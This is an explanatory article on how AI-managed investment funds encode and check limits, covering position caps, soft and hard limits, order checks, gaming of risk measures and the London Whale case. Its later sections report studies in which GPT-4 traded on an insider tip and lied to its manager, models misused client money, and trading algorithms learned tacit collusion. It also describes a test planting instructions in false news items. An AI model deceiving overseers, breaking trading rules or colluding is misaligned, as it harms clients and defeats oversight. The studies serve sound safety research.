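Many AI-managed portfolios fall outside the rule. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that a fund doesn't need a derivatives programme if it expects to keep its derivatives exposure below 10 percent of net assets. The example fund holds only shares, so it doesn't need one. Hedge funds are exempt, as the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel points out, so the rule would not cover the agent-run hedge funds at Magnetar and Abundance. Their limits depend on what the firms and their investors agree.

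### What "at most 10 percent in one share" leaves open

A fund can break a limit on position size without trading, even though this kind of limit needs no forecast and so looks the easiest to turn into code. Suppose the mandate permits at most 10 percent in one share, and the example fund has 9 percent, or $9 million, in one company. If that company's share price doubles while everything else stays flat, the holding will be worth $18 million in a fund worth $109 million, or 16.5 percent.

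The sentence in the mandate fits two purposes, and whether the fund should sell depends on which one the trustees had in mind. If they wanted to stop the adviser from placing large bets, the limit needs to be tested only when the fund buys, and the fund can keep the holding. If they wanted to limit the damage that one company can do, the fund has to sell about $7.1 million of the shares to get back to 10 percent.

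A rule that requires selling also needs a deadline. An immediate sale at prices 1 percent worse would cost the fund about $71,000, and the software would have to sell again each time the share outperformed the rest of the portfolio. With 30 days to sell, the fund can wait for better prices, but it carries the extra risk while it waits. If the share fell back to its old price in that time, the fund would lose up to $9 million.

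A position limit must specify how to count derivatives. Suppose that before the price doubled, when the share cost $200, the fund also bought call options on 20,000 shares at $10 each, or $200,000 in total. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price. If the limit counts what the fund paid for the options, its position is 9.2 percent, within the limit. If it counts the $4 million value of the shares that the options cover, the position is 13 percent. A third method multiplies that value by the option's delta, which is how much the option's price moves when the share price moves by a dollar. With a delta of 0.5, the position is 11 percent.

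"One share" has the same problem. Some companies have two classes of share, and an exchange-traded fund in the portfolio may hold shares in a company that the portfolio also owns directly.

A version that software can apply is therefore much longer than the original sentence. For example:

> Add the value of all classes of a company's shares to the delta-adjusted value of options on them, and divide by net assets at the previous close. Block any purchase that would take the result above 10 percent. If price changes take it above 10 percent, sell down to 10 percent within 30 days. If it passes 15 percent, alert the risk manager the same day.

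Trustees could reasonably disagree with every line of this, so they should see it before a developer writes the code.

### Hard and soft limits in the March 2026 run

Limits can be hard or soft. The system blocks any order that would take the portfolio past a hard limit. It alerts a manager when the portfolio crosses a soft limit, which is allowed if somebody reports the breach and justifies it to a person.

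*LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents in changing markets, uses a similar split, although there the agent must explain itself to the test. A risk engine automatically rejects any order that would push leverage over a threshold. Other rules come with "trade-off logic". An agent may hold more than 15 percent in cash only if it identifies a market-wide downturn, and it may buy outside its preferred sectors if it explains the cost of not holding them. The rules also sensibly discourage an agent from doing nothing just to avoid a breach.

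Ang and colleagues included both kinds in the investment policy statement (IPS) for their 44-agent pipeline. The table compares the IPS limits with the portfolio the agents recommended in March 2026.

| Limit in the IPS | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 18 permitted asset classes | Hard | Met |
| Tracking error of at most 6% against 60% shares and 40% bonds | Hard | 2.41% |
| Return of 3–4% a year above inflation | Soft | 6.87% expected, before inflation |
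| Volatility of 8–12% | Soft | 7.54%, below the band |
| Drawdown of at most 25% | Soft | 25.6% in a simulation |

The return target depends on inflation, which the pipeline's economy agent expected to rise towards 3 percent. That would leave a real return of about 3.9 percent, within the target. The drawdown comes from a simulation that holds the recommended weights fixed from 1996 to 2026. In the same simulation, the mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds fell by 34.3 percent. The difference arises largely because the recommended portfolio has only 44.9 percent in shares, as the researchers acknowledge.

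The volatility and drawdown misses go to the investment committee in the board memo, and the committee can approve or reject each one. The chief risk officer agent flagged the low volatility, but the CIO agent accepted it as a deliberate choice late in the economic cycle and did not add riskier assets to correct it. The committee receives no such reports for hard limits, because the CIO agent may not recommend a portfolio that breaks one. In this run the tracking error was less than half of its ceiling, so the committee had only misses of soft limits to discuss.

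Ang and colleagues argue that committees already use an IPS this way, and that a written reason for each miss gives people something to approve or reject. Their simulation results are a stronger argument for soft limits. The recommended portfolio's volatility is below the target band, but its drawdown exceeds the limit. Scaling the portfolio up to 8 percent volatility would increase the simulated drawdown to about 27 percent, while moving enough money into cash to reduce the drawdown to 25 percent would lower volatility to about 7.4 percent. Scaling therefore can't satisfy both limits. A different mix of assets might, but an optimiser that treats both limits as hard could also find no solution, or choose an odd portfolio that barely meets them. With soft limits, the people who wrote them can decide how to resolve the conflict.

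The drawback of this flexibility is that it gives the machine more discretion. The agents may miss a soft target when that "better serves the IPS's overriding objective", and the CIO agent decides whether it does. This wording does not distinguish a drawdown of 25.6 percent from one of 40 percent, as long as the memo explains it. Compliance with the IPS also counts for only 15 percent of the score that the CIO agent gives each portfolio method, compared with 25 percent for the past Sharpe ratio. Good simulated returns can therefore offset poor compliance.

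An institution can keep most of the benefit by placing a hard limit behind each soft one. For example, a simulated drawdown above 25 percent could require an explanation, and one above 30 percent could rule the portfolio out. The committee would still hear about small conflicts between its targets, but no explanation could justify a large miss.

Soft limits also suit this pipeline better than they would suit a fund that trades daily. The committee approves the portfolio before any money moves, so it learns of a breach in time to reject the portfolio. If a fund traded daily and its committee met quarterly, the committee could learn of a breach as late as three months after the trade.

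Even the hard ceiling on tracking error depends on an estimate, because one of the pipeline's 44 agents produces the covariance matrix. In March 2026 the true tracking error would have had to be about two and a half times the estimate to reach the 6 percent ceiling, so an error in the estimate probably didn't matter. For a portfolio with an estimated tracking error of 5.8 percent, a small underestimate would be enough to hide a breach.

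### From ordinary language to typed constraints

Ang and colleagues wrote their limits as numbers from the start. But many clients will describe what they want in words, and *OpenPM* presents a method for converting those words into typed constraints, which are fields that accept only one kind of value, such as a number for the largest permitted weight.

The conversion is simplest for three preset words:

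- **Conservative:** at most 5 percent in each share, at most 30 shares, and 10 percent in cash.
- **Balanced:** at most 10 percent in each share and at most 20 shares.
- **Aggressive:** at most 25 percent in each share and at most 10 shares.

If the client writes something else, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model fills in the same fields and rates its confidence in the result. If the confidence is low or the text contradicts itself, the system flags the mandate and applies the balanced preset.

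The conversion happens once, before trading starts, so the models that later build the portfolio can't reinterpret the client's words to suit a trade. But a conversion error affects every later trade, so the client or an adviser should check the completed fields.

Defaulting to the balanced preset makes sense for *OpenPM*, a benchmark with no real client to ask, but it would be a poor choice in a real fund. A cautious retiree who wrote a muddled description would get a preset that permits positions twice as large as the conservative one and has no cash requirement. It would be safer to ask the client again, or to use the strictest preset until someone does.

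The presets also leave out a lot of what clients care about. None of them limits volatility or drawdown, although a retiree is more likely to think about how much money they could lose than about the number of shares. A portfolio with 5 percent in each of 18 chip makers and the rest in cash would count as conservative under them.

After a language model proposes a portfolio, ordinary code adjusts the proposal until it fits the constraints. *OpenPM* calls this code the critic. It removes stocks beyond the permitted number, trims weights that are too large, and scales the portfolio to leave enough cash. When *OpenPM* tested five models under the balanced preset, all 90 of their proposals already met the caps on weight and number of stocks. In 24 of the proposals, the largest weight was exactly 10 percent.

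The critic still had to trim 37 of the 90 proposals to meet a separate cap on shares that are hard to trade in large amounts. The models could not see that cap directly. Of the trimmed proposals, 33 came from the two weakest models, which made 36 proposals between them. A model can therefore follow the limits in its instructions and still break a portfolio's other limits.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

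A developer can put a limit in the model's prompt and trust the model to respect it, or have separate code check the model's output. A prompt is easier to write than code and can include exceptions that would be hard to program. *OpenPM*'s 90 proposals also suggest that current models usually follow a clear numerical limit.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from two cryptocurrency platforms where users configure their own agents. When users specified a leverage in their written instructions, the agents' chosen leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

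Prompt instructions to think about risk worked much worse. On the newer platform, agents typically traded with five times leverage, so the exchange would forcibly close, or liquidate, a position after the price moved somewhat less than 20 percent against it. The developers told the agents to calculate how far the price was from the liquidation point before opening a position. The agents stated this distance in 45 percent of cases, and chose the same position sizes whether they stated it or not. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the others.

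The calculation didn't necessarily cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents mentioned the distance when they were already trading aggressively. But the calculation didn't restrain them. Median leverage was also the same in the calmest and most volatile markets, although a sensible trader would borrow less when prices swing more.

The two platforms also resolved conflicts between a user's settings and written strategy in opposite ways. Both let users set a trading frequency from one to five and write a strategy. On the older platform the setting took priority, and insistent text increased trading only within the range the setting allowed. On the newer one, the text routinely overrode the setting. Users of both platforms treated the setting as a commitment, so many on the newer one were relying on a limit that had no effect.

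Barton and colleagues work for the company that built the platforms, and most accounts on the newer one held simulated money. The exact rates probably don't carry over to a fund of large US shares. The conflict between a setting and a written instruction could arise in any system that accepts both.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) argues for keeping limits out of the prompt altogether. It describes agents for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Code checks every order against caps on trade size, total exposure, and combined exposure to contracts tied to the same event. The last cap matters because ten small bets on one election can amount to one large bet. The code also closes positions that have lost too much and stops new purchases when the drawdown passes a threshold. It records a reason for each rejected order so that a person can inspect it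 later.

Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, go further and try to put the limits out of the agents' reach. Their system, Steward, uses nine agents to manage US shares and funds, and no person approves its trades. It ran from April to September 2026 on a $100,000 paper-trading account.

The portfolio manager agent fills in a form with a stock, a target weight and its reasons, but it cannot send an order itself. The weight field accepts nothing above 20 percent. Code then turns the form into an order, sets a stop (a price at which the account will sell automatically) and limits the position so that a fall to the stop loses at most 0.5 percent of the account. If the example fund used this rule, it could risk $500,000 on each purchase. With a stop 10 percent below the purchase price, then however confident the agent was, the largest position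 would be $5 million.

Next, a separate piece of code rejects any purchase that would:

- make the cash balance negative;
- put more than 20 percent of the account in one position or 40 percent in one sector;
- take net exposure above 90 percent;
- have no stop;
- follow a loss of 3 percent or more on the same day.

Orders that pass the code's checks go to a risk manager agent, a language model that can reject or shrink them but cannot approve anything the code has blocked. If the agent fails to give a usable answer, the system rejects the whole plan. This sequence is sensible because the language model can only make the portfolio safer than the code requires.

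Steward also rewrites some of its own instructions. Every quarter, one agent reviews the results and uses another form to propose additions to other agents' prompts. The form's list of agents leaves out the risk manager and the agent that reviews existing positions, so no proposal can apply to those two. The order checks are in code that no prompt can change.

The people who run the system can change the limits, but the agents cannot. A rule against borrowing took effect on 19 April, eleven days after the start. In the first quarterly review, the system held back a proposed instruction because it was 282 characters long and the cap was 200. By the next review, the cap was 300. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but anyone relying on Steward's limits needs to know who can edit the code and whether anyone else reviews the edits.

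Feng and colleagues tested whether a false news item could get past these defences. In 30 replays of past decisions, they gave the portfolio manager agent items containing instructions such as putting 45 percent of the account in one share. The agent followed none of them, though the form would not have allowed a 45 percent target anyway. The result is encouraging about the model, but it doesn't show whether the code behind it would have stopped a bad decision, because the model never made one in response to the instructions.

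Steward gained 5.0 percent during the trial, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.4 percent. A simulation of what the agents intended to hold, including their exits and the risk manager's changes, returned 12.2 percent. The order checks explain part of this gap because they reduced some purchases. The market did not fill many other orders, and some stops sold shares during the day while the simulation kept them. Limits usually reduce returns in a rising market, and five months is too short to judge whether they were worth it.

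### Checks before and after a trade

Steward checks orders before trading. A pre-trade check calculates the portfolio that would result from an order and blocks the order if that portfolio would break a limit. This works for position size, leverage and permitted assets, and for tracking error if the software can calculate it fast enough.

Pre-trade checks have to count orders that are still waiting to be filled. Suppose the example fund has 8 percent in a share and sends two orders to buy another 1.5 percent each. If each order is checked separately against the current holding, it passes because it would raise the holding to only 9.5 percent. Together the orders would raise it to 11 percent, which is over the limit.

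The checks also have to allow trades that reduce a breach. If a holding has grown to 16.5 percent against a 10 percent limit, a sale that cuts it to 14 percent still leaves it over the limit. A rule that blocks every order that leaves a holding above 10 percent would block this sale and keep the holding at 16.5 percent. Steward avoids this problem because its exposure limits apply only to purchases.

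A portfolio can also break a limit when there is no order to check. If the example fund's estimated volatility rises from 16 to 32 percent, its one-day VaR rises from $2.3 million to $4.7 million, even though it holds the same shares. A drawdown can also grow without any trades. Only a post-trade check, which looks at the actual portfolio at regular intervals, will catch these breaches.

Steward's post-trade check is a circuit breaker that runs every 30 minutes without a language model. If the account has lost 3 percent that day, the breaker cancels pending buy orders and sells everything. It never triggered during the trial. Losses can go well past 3 percent between checks, and the breaker then sells at whatever prices the market offers.

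Feng and colleagues also tested the coded rules on prices from 2015 to 2026, replacing the agents with a simple strategy of buying recent winners. The worst drawdown was 61 percent without the rules, 33 percent with all of them, and 60 percent with all of them except the circuit breaker. The breaker made little difference in the 2022 sell-off, when the drawdown was 27 percent without any rules, 19 percent with all of them except the breaker, and 18 percent with the full set.

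These results support using both kinds of check, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the simulation, the breaker sells at the end of a bad day and buys back the next morning, so its direct effect is to miss overnight price changes. That is a narrow basis for such a large improvement, which could easily disappear with different shares or dates. When the researchers bought random shares instead, the rules lowered the typical worst drawdown from 37 to 28 percent, but also lowered the annual return from 17 to 14 percent. The Sharpe ratio hardly changed, which suggests that the rules mainly reduced risk without improving the trade-off between risk and return.

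Another post-trade check compares the software's record of the portfolio with the broker's. All the limits above rely on the software's record. If it shows 10,000 shares when the fund holds 15,000, a purchase can pass every test and still break the position limit. Singh (2026), in *The Agentic ETF*, describes Scalar Field, a platform that makes this comparison continuously. If the broker's record shows smaller holdings than a strategy should have, the platform freezes the strategy until the two records match. The paper comes from the platform's research arm and does not test how well the freeze works.

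Freezing a strategy is reasonable when a record may be wrong, because any further order could make things worse. But a frozen strategy can't sell, so if the market is falling, the fund keeps losing money until the person on call finds and corrects the discrepancy.

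## How can an AI keep within its limits and still work against the client?

Checks before and after each trade compare the portfolio with a set of numbers that are only proxies for what the investors want. Members of a pension plan, for example, want it to pay their pensions for the next 40 years. Nobody can measure at the end of a month whether it will, so the trustees look at the Sharpe ratio, VaR and the return against the benchmark. These measures usually improve when the members' prospects do, but sometimes one improves when the prospects don't. Software that maximises a measure will tend to find these exceptions in its data, and a person whose pay depends on the measure has a reason to look for them.

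### A strategy that looks perfect until it fails

Suppose a fund's strategy has a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 percent each month and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Its expected monthly return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01%, so on average it loses a little money. The chance of 36 gains in a row is 0.99³⁶, or about 70 percent. A trustee who looks at the fund after three years will most likely find a total gain of 43 percent and no losing months.

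The usual risk measures look just as good. The fund loses money in one month out of a hundred, so its 95 percent VaR, which leaves out the worst month in twenty, shows no loss. SEC Rule 18f-4 uses 99 percent VaR, which would also miss the danger if the chance of ruin were slightly below 1 percent. The flawless record has no drawdown, and because every month's return is the same, its measured volatility is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

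Now suppose the adviser takes 20 percent of each month's gain as a performance fee. If the fund starts with $100 million, these are the results after three years:

| Outcome | Probability | Investors have | Adviser has earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 70% | $133.2 million | $8.3 million |
| Crash | 30% | Nothing | $3.6 million on average |
| Average of both | | $92.8 million | $6.9 million |

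The adviser never has to return a fee, so it can't lose. The investors lose $7.2 million on average, and nearly all of that goes to the adviser.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how anyone with access to the options market can build a strategy like this. In its example, a fund manager sells 101 million options that each pay the buyer $1 if the share market falls below a certain level that month. The level is so low that each option sells for just under one cent. The sale brings in $1 million, which raises the fund from $100 million to $101 million. If the market stays above the level, the options expire and the fund is up 1 percent, but if the market falls below it, the fund owes its entire $101 million.

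Whether a leverage limit would block this trade depends on how the limit counts options. The options add $1 million to the fund's exposure if they are counted at market value, but $101 million if they are counted at the most the fund could owe.

Foster and Young prove that, with such strategies, a manager with no skill can copy the returns of any skilled manager until the fund crashes, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. To beat the benchmark by a factor *x* in one period, the copier needs a bet that succeeds with a probability of at least 1/*x*. For 1 percent a month, that is 1/1.01, or about 99 percent, nearly the same as in the example above.

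The fees can be large. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that charges 2 percent of its assets a year plus 20 percent of any return above a safe rate of 5 percent. By their calculation, a skilled manager who beats the safe rate by 10 percent every year for ten years earns over $80 million. A copier with no skill can expect to earn more than $40 million.

### Why changing the fee doesn't help much

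Investors have tried to fix this problem with better contracts. Hedge funds most often use a high-water mark, which allows a performance fee only when the fund's value exceeds its previous peak. Foster and Young point out that a copier who keeps the fund's money in safe bonds reaches a new peak in every period until the crash, so the high-water mark never reduces the fee.

Investors could also postpone the performance fee for ten years. In Foster and Young's example, the copier's fund has a 38.6 percent chance of lasting that long, and if it does, the fee is $43.3 million. Their working paper gives $43.3 million as the expected fee, but that figure ignores the chance of a crash. Accounting for a crash reduces the expected fee to about $17 million. That is still a large fee for a manager with no skill, who also collects the management fee in the meantime.

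Requiring managers to invest their own money doesn't deter a copier who cares only about the average outcome, because the options bet costs the copier's own stake nothing on average and the copier still collects the fees. The manager may also be able to cancel out the stake with trades in a personal account.

Any penalty for losses large enough to keep out the copier also keeps out the skilled manager. Suppose the manager has to deposit $10 million for a year and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can reliably beat the safe rate by 10 percent could make $1 million by investing that money instead, and so will want a fee of more than $1 million. The copier has a 91 percent chance of collecting the fee and a 9 percent chance of losing the deposit, a bet that also becomes worthwhile when the fee exceeds $1 million.

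These arguments assume that the copier doesn't mind risk, but many real managers would hate to see their fund collapse. Foster and Young reply that a cautious copier could start several funds with independent bets, so some would almost certainly survive.

In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that people without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. Clawbacks, which make managers return past bonuses, don't solve the problem. They say such reforms need to come with transparency about the manager's positions and strategies. This suggests a practical advantage for AI-managed funds, since an adviser can record every input, order and model version at low cost, though the record only helps investors if the adviser shows it to them or to someone they trust.

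Studies of real mutual funds are less alarming than the theory. Servaes and Sigurdsson, in *The Costs and Benefits of Performance Fees in Mutual Funds*, found that funds with performance fees earned risk-adjusted returns 0.50 percent a year lower than other funds. The gap came mostly from funds that had an easy benchmark or lacked one that moves with the market. Funds with performance fees were no more volatile than the rest, but volatility is a poor measure of a hidden risk of ruin.

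Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2025), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, found that stronger short-term incentives led managers to take more risk relative to their benchmark, but the value of future fees weakened this effect. Software has no future fees to protect, so if its target covers only the next month, it won't account for the next ten years unless a person designs it to.

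### Raising the Sharpe ratio without skill

The Sharpe ratio is easy to game partly because it counts unusually good returns as risk. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) illustrate this in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* with an imaginary analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will beat the others. Every year from 1981 to 1999, the analyst buys the better half and bets against the worse half, typically gaining between 20 and 140 percent. Yet the gains vary so much from year to year that the Sharpe ratio barely exceeds 3 in half of the industries.

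A manager can therefore raise the Sharpe ratio by giving up the best returns. Suppose a fund is equally likely to return −10, 10 or 30 percent above the risk-free rate in a year. Its average is 10 percent, its volatility is 16.3 percent and its Sharpe ratio is 0.61. The manager then sells an option that gives the buyer everything above 10 percent, for a price equal to 3 percent of the fund. The possible returns are now −7, 13 and 13 percent. The average falls to 6.3 percent, but the volatility falls to 9.4 percent and the Sharpe ratio rises to 0.67. If the manager borrows to bring the average back up to 10 percent, the worst return becomes −11 percent, compared with −10 percent originally.

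Goetzmann and colleagues derive the strategy with the highest possible Sharpe ratio for a manager who can trade options freely. The manager gives up the highest returns and sells insurance against large market falls, so the fund makes modest, regular profits but occasionally suffers a very large loss. *Performance Maximization of Actively Managed Funds* (Guasoni, Huberman and Wang, 2011) describes a similar way to inflate alpha, the part of a fund's return that its benchmark doesn't explain. The manager holds the benchmark and sells options on it.

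Goetzmann and colleagues also give a real example from a Wall Street Journal report. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. It apparently earned part of its returns by selling options that would cost it money if share prices fell sharply. Its manager reportedly promised profits of 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the shares tied to the options fell by more than 30 percent. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

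The same team proposed a better measure in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), which also found that gaming can have a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading costs are high. Breaking Down Finance's *Manipulation Proof Performance Measure (MPPM)* explains how it works for practitioners. The formula is:

Θ = ln(average of [(1 + *r*)/(1 + *f*)]^(1 − *ρ*)) / ((1 − *ρ*) × Δ*t*)

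Here *r* is the fund's return in each period, *f* is the risk-free rate, and Δ*t* is the length of a period in years. The number *ρ* sets how heavily the measure penalizes losses. The result is roughly the steady yearly return above the risk-free rate that an investor would value as much as the fund's actual returns.

Suppose a fund gains 1 percent in each of 35 months and loses 30 percent in one other month, with a risk-free rate of zero. Its investors lose 0.8 percent overall, but the average monthly return is slightly positive, so the yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.09. With *ρ* set to 3, the manipulation-proof measure is −5.8 percent a year. The measure is called "manipulation-proof" because a manager can't expect to raise it by trading without real information.

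Even this measure reflects a crash only if the data include one. The strategy that gains 1 percent a month gets an excellent score of 11.9 percent a year if it goes three years without a loss. A single month of total loss would reduce the score to minus infinity, but only after the client had lost the money.

An AI can find such a strategy without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise the Sharpe ratio on ten years of data without a crash. Selling insurance against crashes will look like profit without risk, and the model will sell as much of it as the limits allow. Foster and Young argue that with human managers, too, it makes little difference to investors whether the manager is a fraud or sincerely mistakes luck for skill.

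Flawed test data make this more likely. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues surveyed, only 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, the error of testing a strategy only on companies that still exist. If the data leave out every company that went bankrupt, buying shares after a steep fall will look much safer than it is.

### How JPMorgan's traders got back under their limit

A fund can also meet a risk limit by changing how it measures risk. The best-known case is that of the "London Whale", a JPMorgan Chase trader in London whose positions in credit derivatives were so large that they moved the market. These contracts pay out when companies default on their debts. The positions belonged to the bank's chief investment office and lost about $6 billion in 2012. People chose the trades and calculated the risk in spreadsheets, without AI.

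In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the limit for the whole bank. According to the US Senate report, excerpted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), analysts had concluded that the existing VaR model overstated the risk. The office hurriedly adopted a new model at the end of the month, while it was still over the limits and without the required approval from its regulator. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the same report, calculated risk fell by 50 percent overnight. That brought the office back within its limit, although the trades were no safer.

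The people taking the risk had influence over the new measure. The Senate investigators found that the model's developer ran it at the portfolio manager's request. The traders, risk staff and analysts had often attacked risk measures that made their positions look dangerous and had proposed changes that would lower the results.

Part of the fall in VaR came from a spreadsheet error that the bank's own investigation found, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The modeller meant to divide by the average of two rates, but the formula divided by their sum, which halved the result. An internal review had noticed that the spreadsheets were prone to error, but the bank approved the model anyway. An error that raised the VaR would probably have been corrected sooner, because the traders would have complained.

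JPMorgan treated its VaR limit as a soft limit. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Senate investigators that a breach was supposed to prompt discussion, not automatically freeze the positions. But the investigators found few messages or calls in which anyone asked whether the strategy made sense, and many breaches ended when someone raised the limit. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase described its Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as poor.

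The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* describes concerns that the change in the reported VaR may also have left investors outside the bank without adequate information about the risks.

An AI-managed fund faces a similar danger if the same people or agents both seek returns and maintain the risk model. Suppose the example fund has a one-day VaR limit of $3 million and its positions have a VaR of $3.4 million. If a new model estimates the VaR of the same positions at $1.7 million, the fund can increase them by about three-quarters and still comply. If the meta agent in the 44-agent pipeline could edit the code behind the covariance estimates, it could allow riskier portfolios without changing the tracking error ceiling.

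A new risk model may be more accurate than the old one. A sensible rule is to run both for a few months and have someone outside the trading team explain any difference. Until then, if the new model gives half the VaR for the same positions, the fund could halve the limit.

### When many agents share one language model

Using many agents can give a false sense of safety. If the 21 portfolio builders in Ang and colleagues' pipeline run on the same language model, they may share its mistakes, and a reviewer may miss an error for the same reason another agent made it. Ang and colleagues consider this the risk most likely to concern a chief investment officer, because it can turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet".

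A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of *c*, their average is as good as the average of this many independent forecasts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 21 forecasts are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Suppose each forecast of a share's return is typically wrong by four percentage points. The average of 21 independent forecasts would be wrong by about 0.9 points, but with this correlation it is wrong by 2.9 points. Adding a thousand more agents would barely reduce the error, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can't exceed 1/*c*, where *c* is the correlation, and here that limit is two.

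In March 2026 the pipeline recommended a portfolio with 23.1 percent in medium- and long-term US government bonds, which lose value when inflation and interest rates rise unexpectedly. One agent's view of inflation fed into all the forecasts. If that view was too optimistic, and the reviewers ran on the same model as that agent, 42 favourable reviews would provide little reassurance.

One of the two remedies Ang and colleagues propose is to mix the agents with fixed optimisers, formulas that give the same answer whichever language model runs them. The pipeline already does this to some extent, because its portfolio builders call standard formulas. An equal split across all assets, for example, doesn't depend on return forecasts. The five methods designed around return forecasts had a combined weight of only 19.5 percent in the March 2026 recommendation, which limits the damage from a shared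 forecasting error.

But formulas that share inputs are not fully independent, and five optimisers given the same bad forecast will tend to make the same bad purchase. A language model also chose how to combine the 21 portfolios. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that the danger lies mainly in steps like this, where a language model acts as a judge.

The other remedy is to use models from different companies. Ang and colleagues suggest testing this by rerunning the pipeline with a different model family for each group of portfolio methods, but they report no results. The improvement may be only partial. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors,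 even when they came from different companies.

Mixing models also leaves the agents with the same information, which mattered at least as much as the choice of model in the *OpenPM* test. An adviser who wants independent opinions should give some agents different sources as well as different models, and measure how often they are wrong in the same direction.

### Inside information and client money

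Nothing described so far required breaking a rule. Researchers have also tested whether language models will break a rule they have been told about if doing so is profitable.

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. GPT-4 acted as a trader at an invented firm, with simulated market data and a tool for placing orders. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and GPT-4's searches for good trades failed. Then a colleague sent it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on important information that isn't public.

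GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs. In most of those, it gave its manager a different reason for the trade, and it usually stuck to the false account when the manager asked directly about inside information. Nobody had told it to break the rule or to lie. Changing the amount of pressure, the warnings in the instructions and the chance of getting caught affected how often the model broke the rule.

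*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would misuse client money. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after misusing its customers' deposits. The researchers asked nine models to act as the chief executive of a financial firm that could use its customers' assets to repay its own debts. They varied the expected profit, the executive's attitude to risk and the strength of regulation.

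The models differed greatly in how often they took the money. They generally responded to incentives as economic theory predicts, though some much more strongly than others. For advisers, this means a model that behaves well in a calm test could behave differently when the expected profit is higher or the fund is in trouble.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reused the insider-trading scenario with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They tested whether a simple statistical detector could recognise deception from the model's internal activity, without relying on what it wrote. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the detector caught between 95 and 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their tests, including a test in which the model concealed an insider trade. The researchers still considered such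 detectors too weak to be a robust defence. An adviser would also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide.

These rates may well not apply to a live fund. The researchers built the scenarios to make rule-breaking tempting, and a real trader rarely gets an explicit illegal tip just after several failed searches. In the study of client money, the models only described what they would do in a role. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models were trained differently. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with real money, in which case the experiments would understate the problem.

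The experiments show that this can happen, but they are less useful for estimating how often it will. Even a low rate could matter at scale. If a firm's agents read 200 messages a week that contain inside information and trade on one in a thousand, they would make about ten illegal trades a year.

Limits on position size, leverage and VaR would not block those trades. An insider trade can be small, diversified and profitable, so it would improve the numbers on the trustees' report until a regulator investigated. The agent's explanation isn't a reliable check either, because the agent in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment often gave a false one. It would be safer to keep inside information from the agent and to record everything it reads before each trade. Client money should be held in accounts from which the agent can't make payments.

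### Trading algorithms that learn to compete less

Trading algorithms at different firms can also learn to avoid competing with each other. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares that either of them buys raises the price by $1. Each wants to buy a lot, but the more they buy in total, the less profit there is on each share:

| Shares each trader buys | Profit of each |
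|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 (competition) | $16,000 and $16,000 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 (both hold back) | $18,000 and $18,000 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 (one breaks ranks) | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both traders earn more if they both limit their buying, but either could make an extra $2,250 once by buying more. If the other trader then goes back to competing, the one who bought more earns $2,000 less in every later round than if both had kept limiting their buying. Two of those rounds are enough to outweigh the extra profit. The traders can therefore keep up the arrangement without speaking, as long as each can tell from the price when the other has bought too much.

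Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to find out whether algorithms would learn this by themselves. Several informed traders were reinforcement-learning algorithms, which tried different orders and gradually shifted toward those that had earned the most. Other participants traded for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and market makers set the price. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, but they still settled on strategies that earned them more than competing would have.

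The researchers found two ways for this to happen. In the first, the algorithms learned to respond to suspicious price movements much as the two traders above did. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the algorithms can't tell from the price what the others have done. Price efficiency must also be limited, meaning that prices reflect only part of what the informed traders know.

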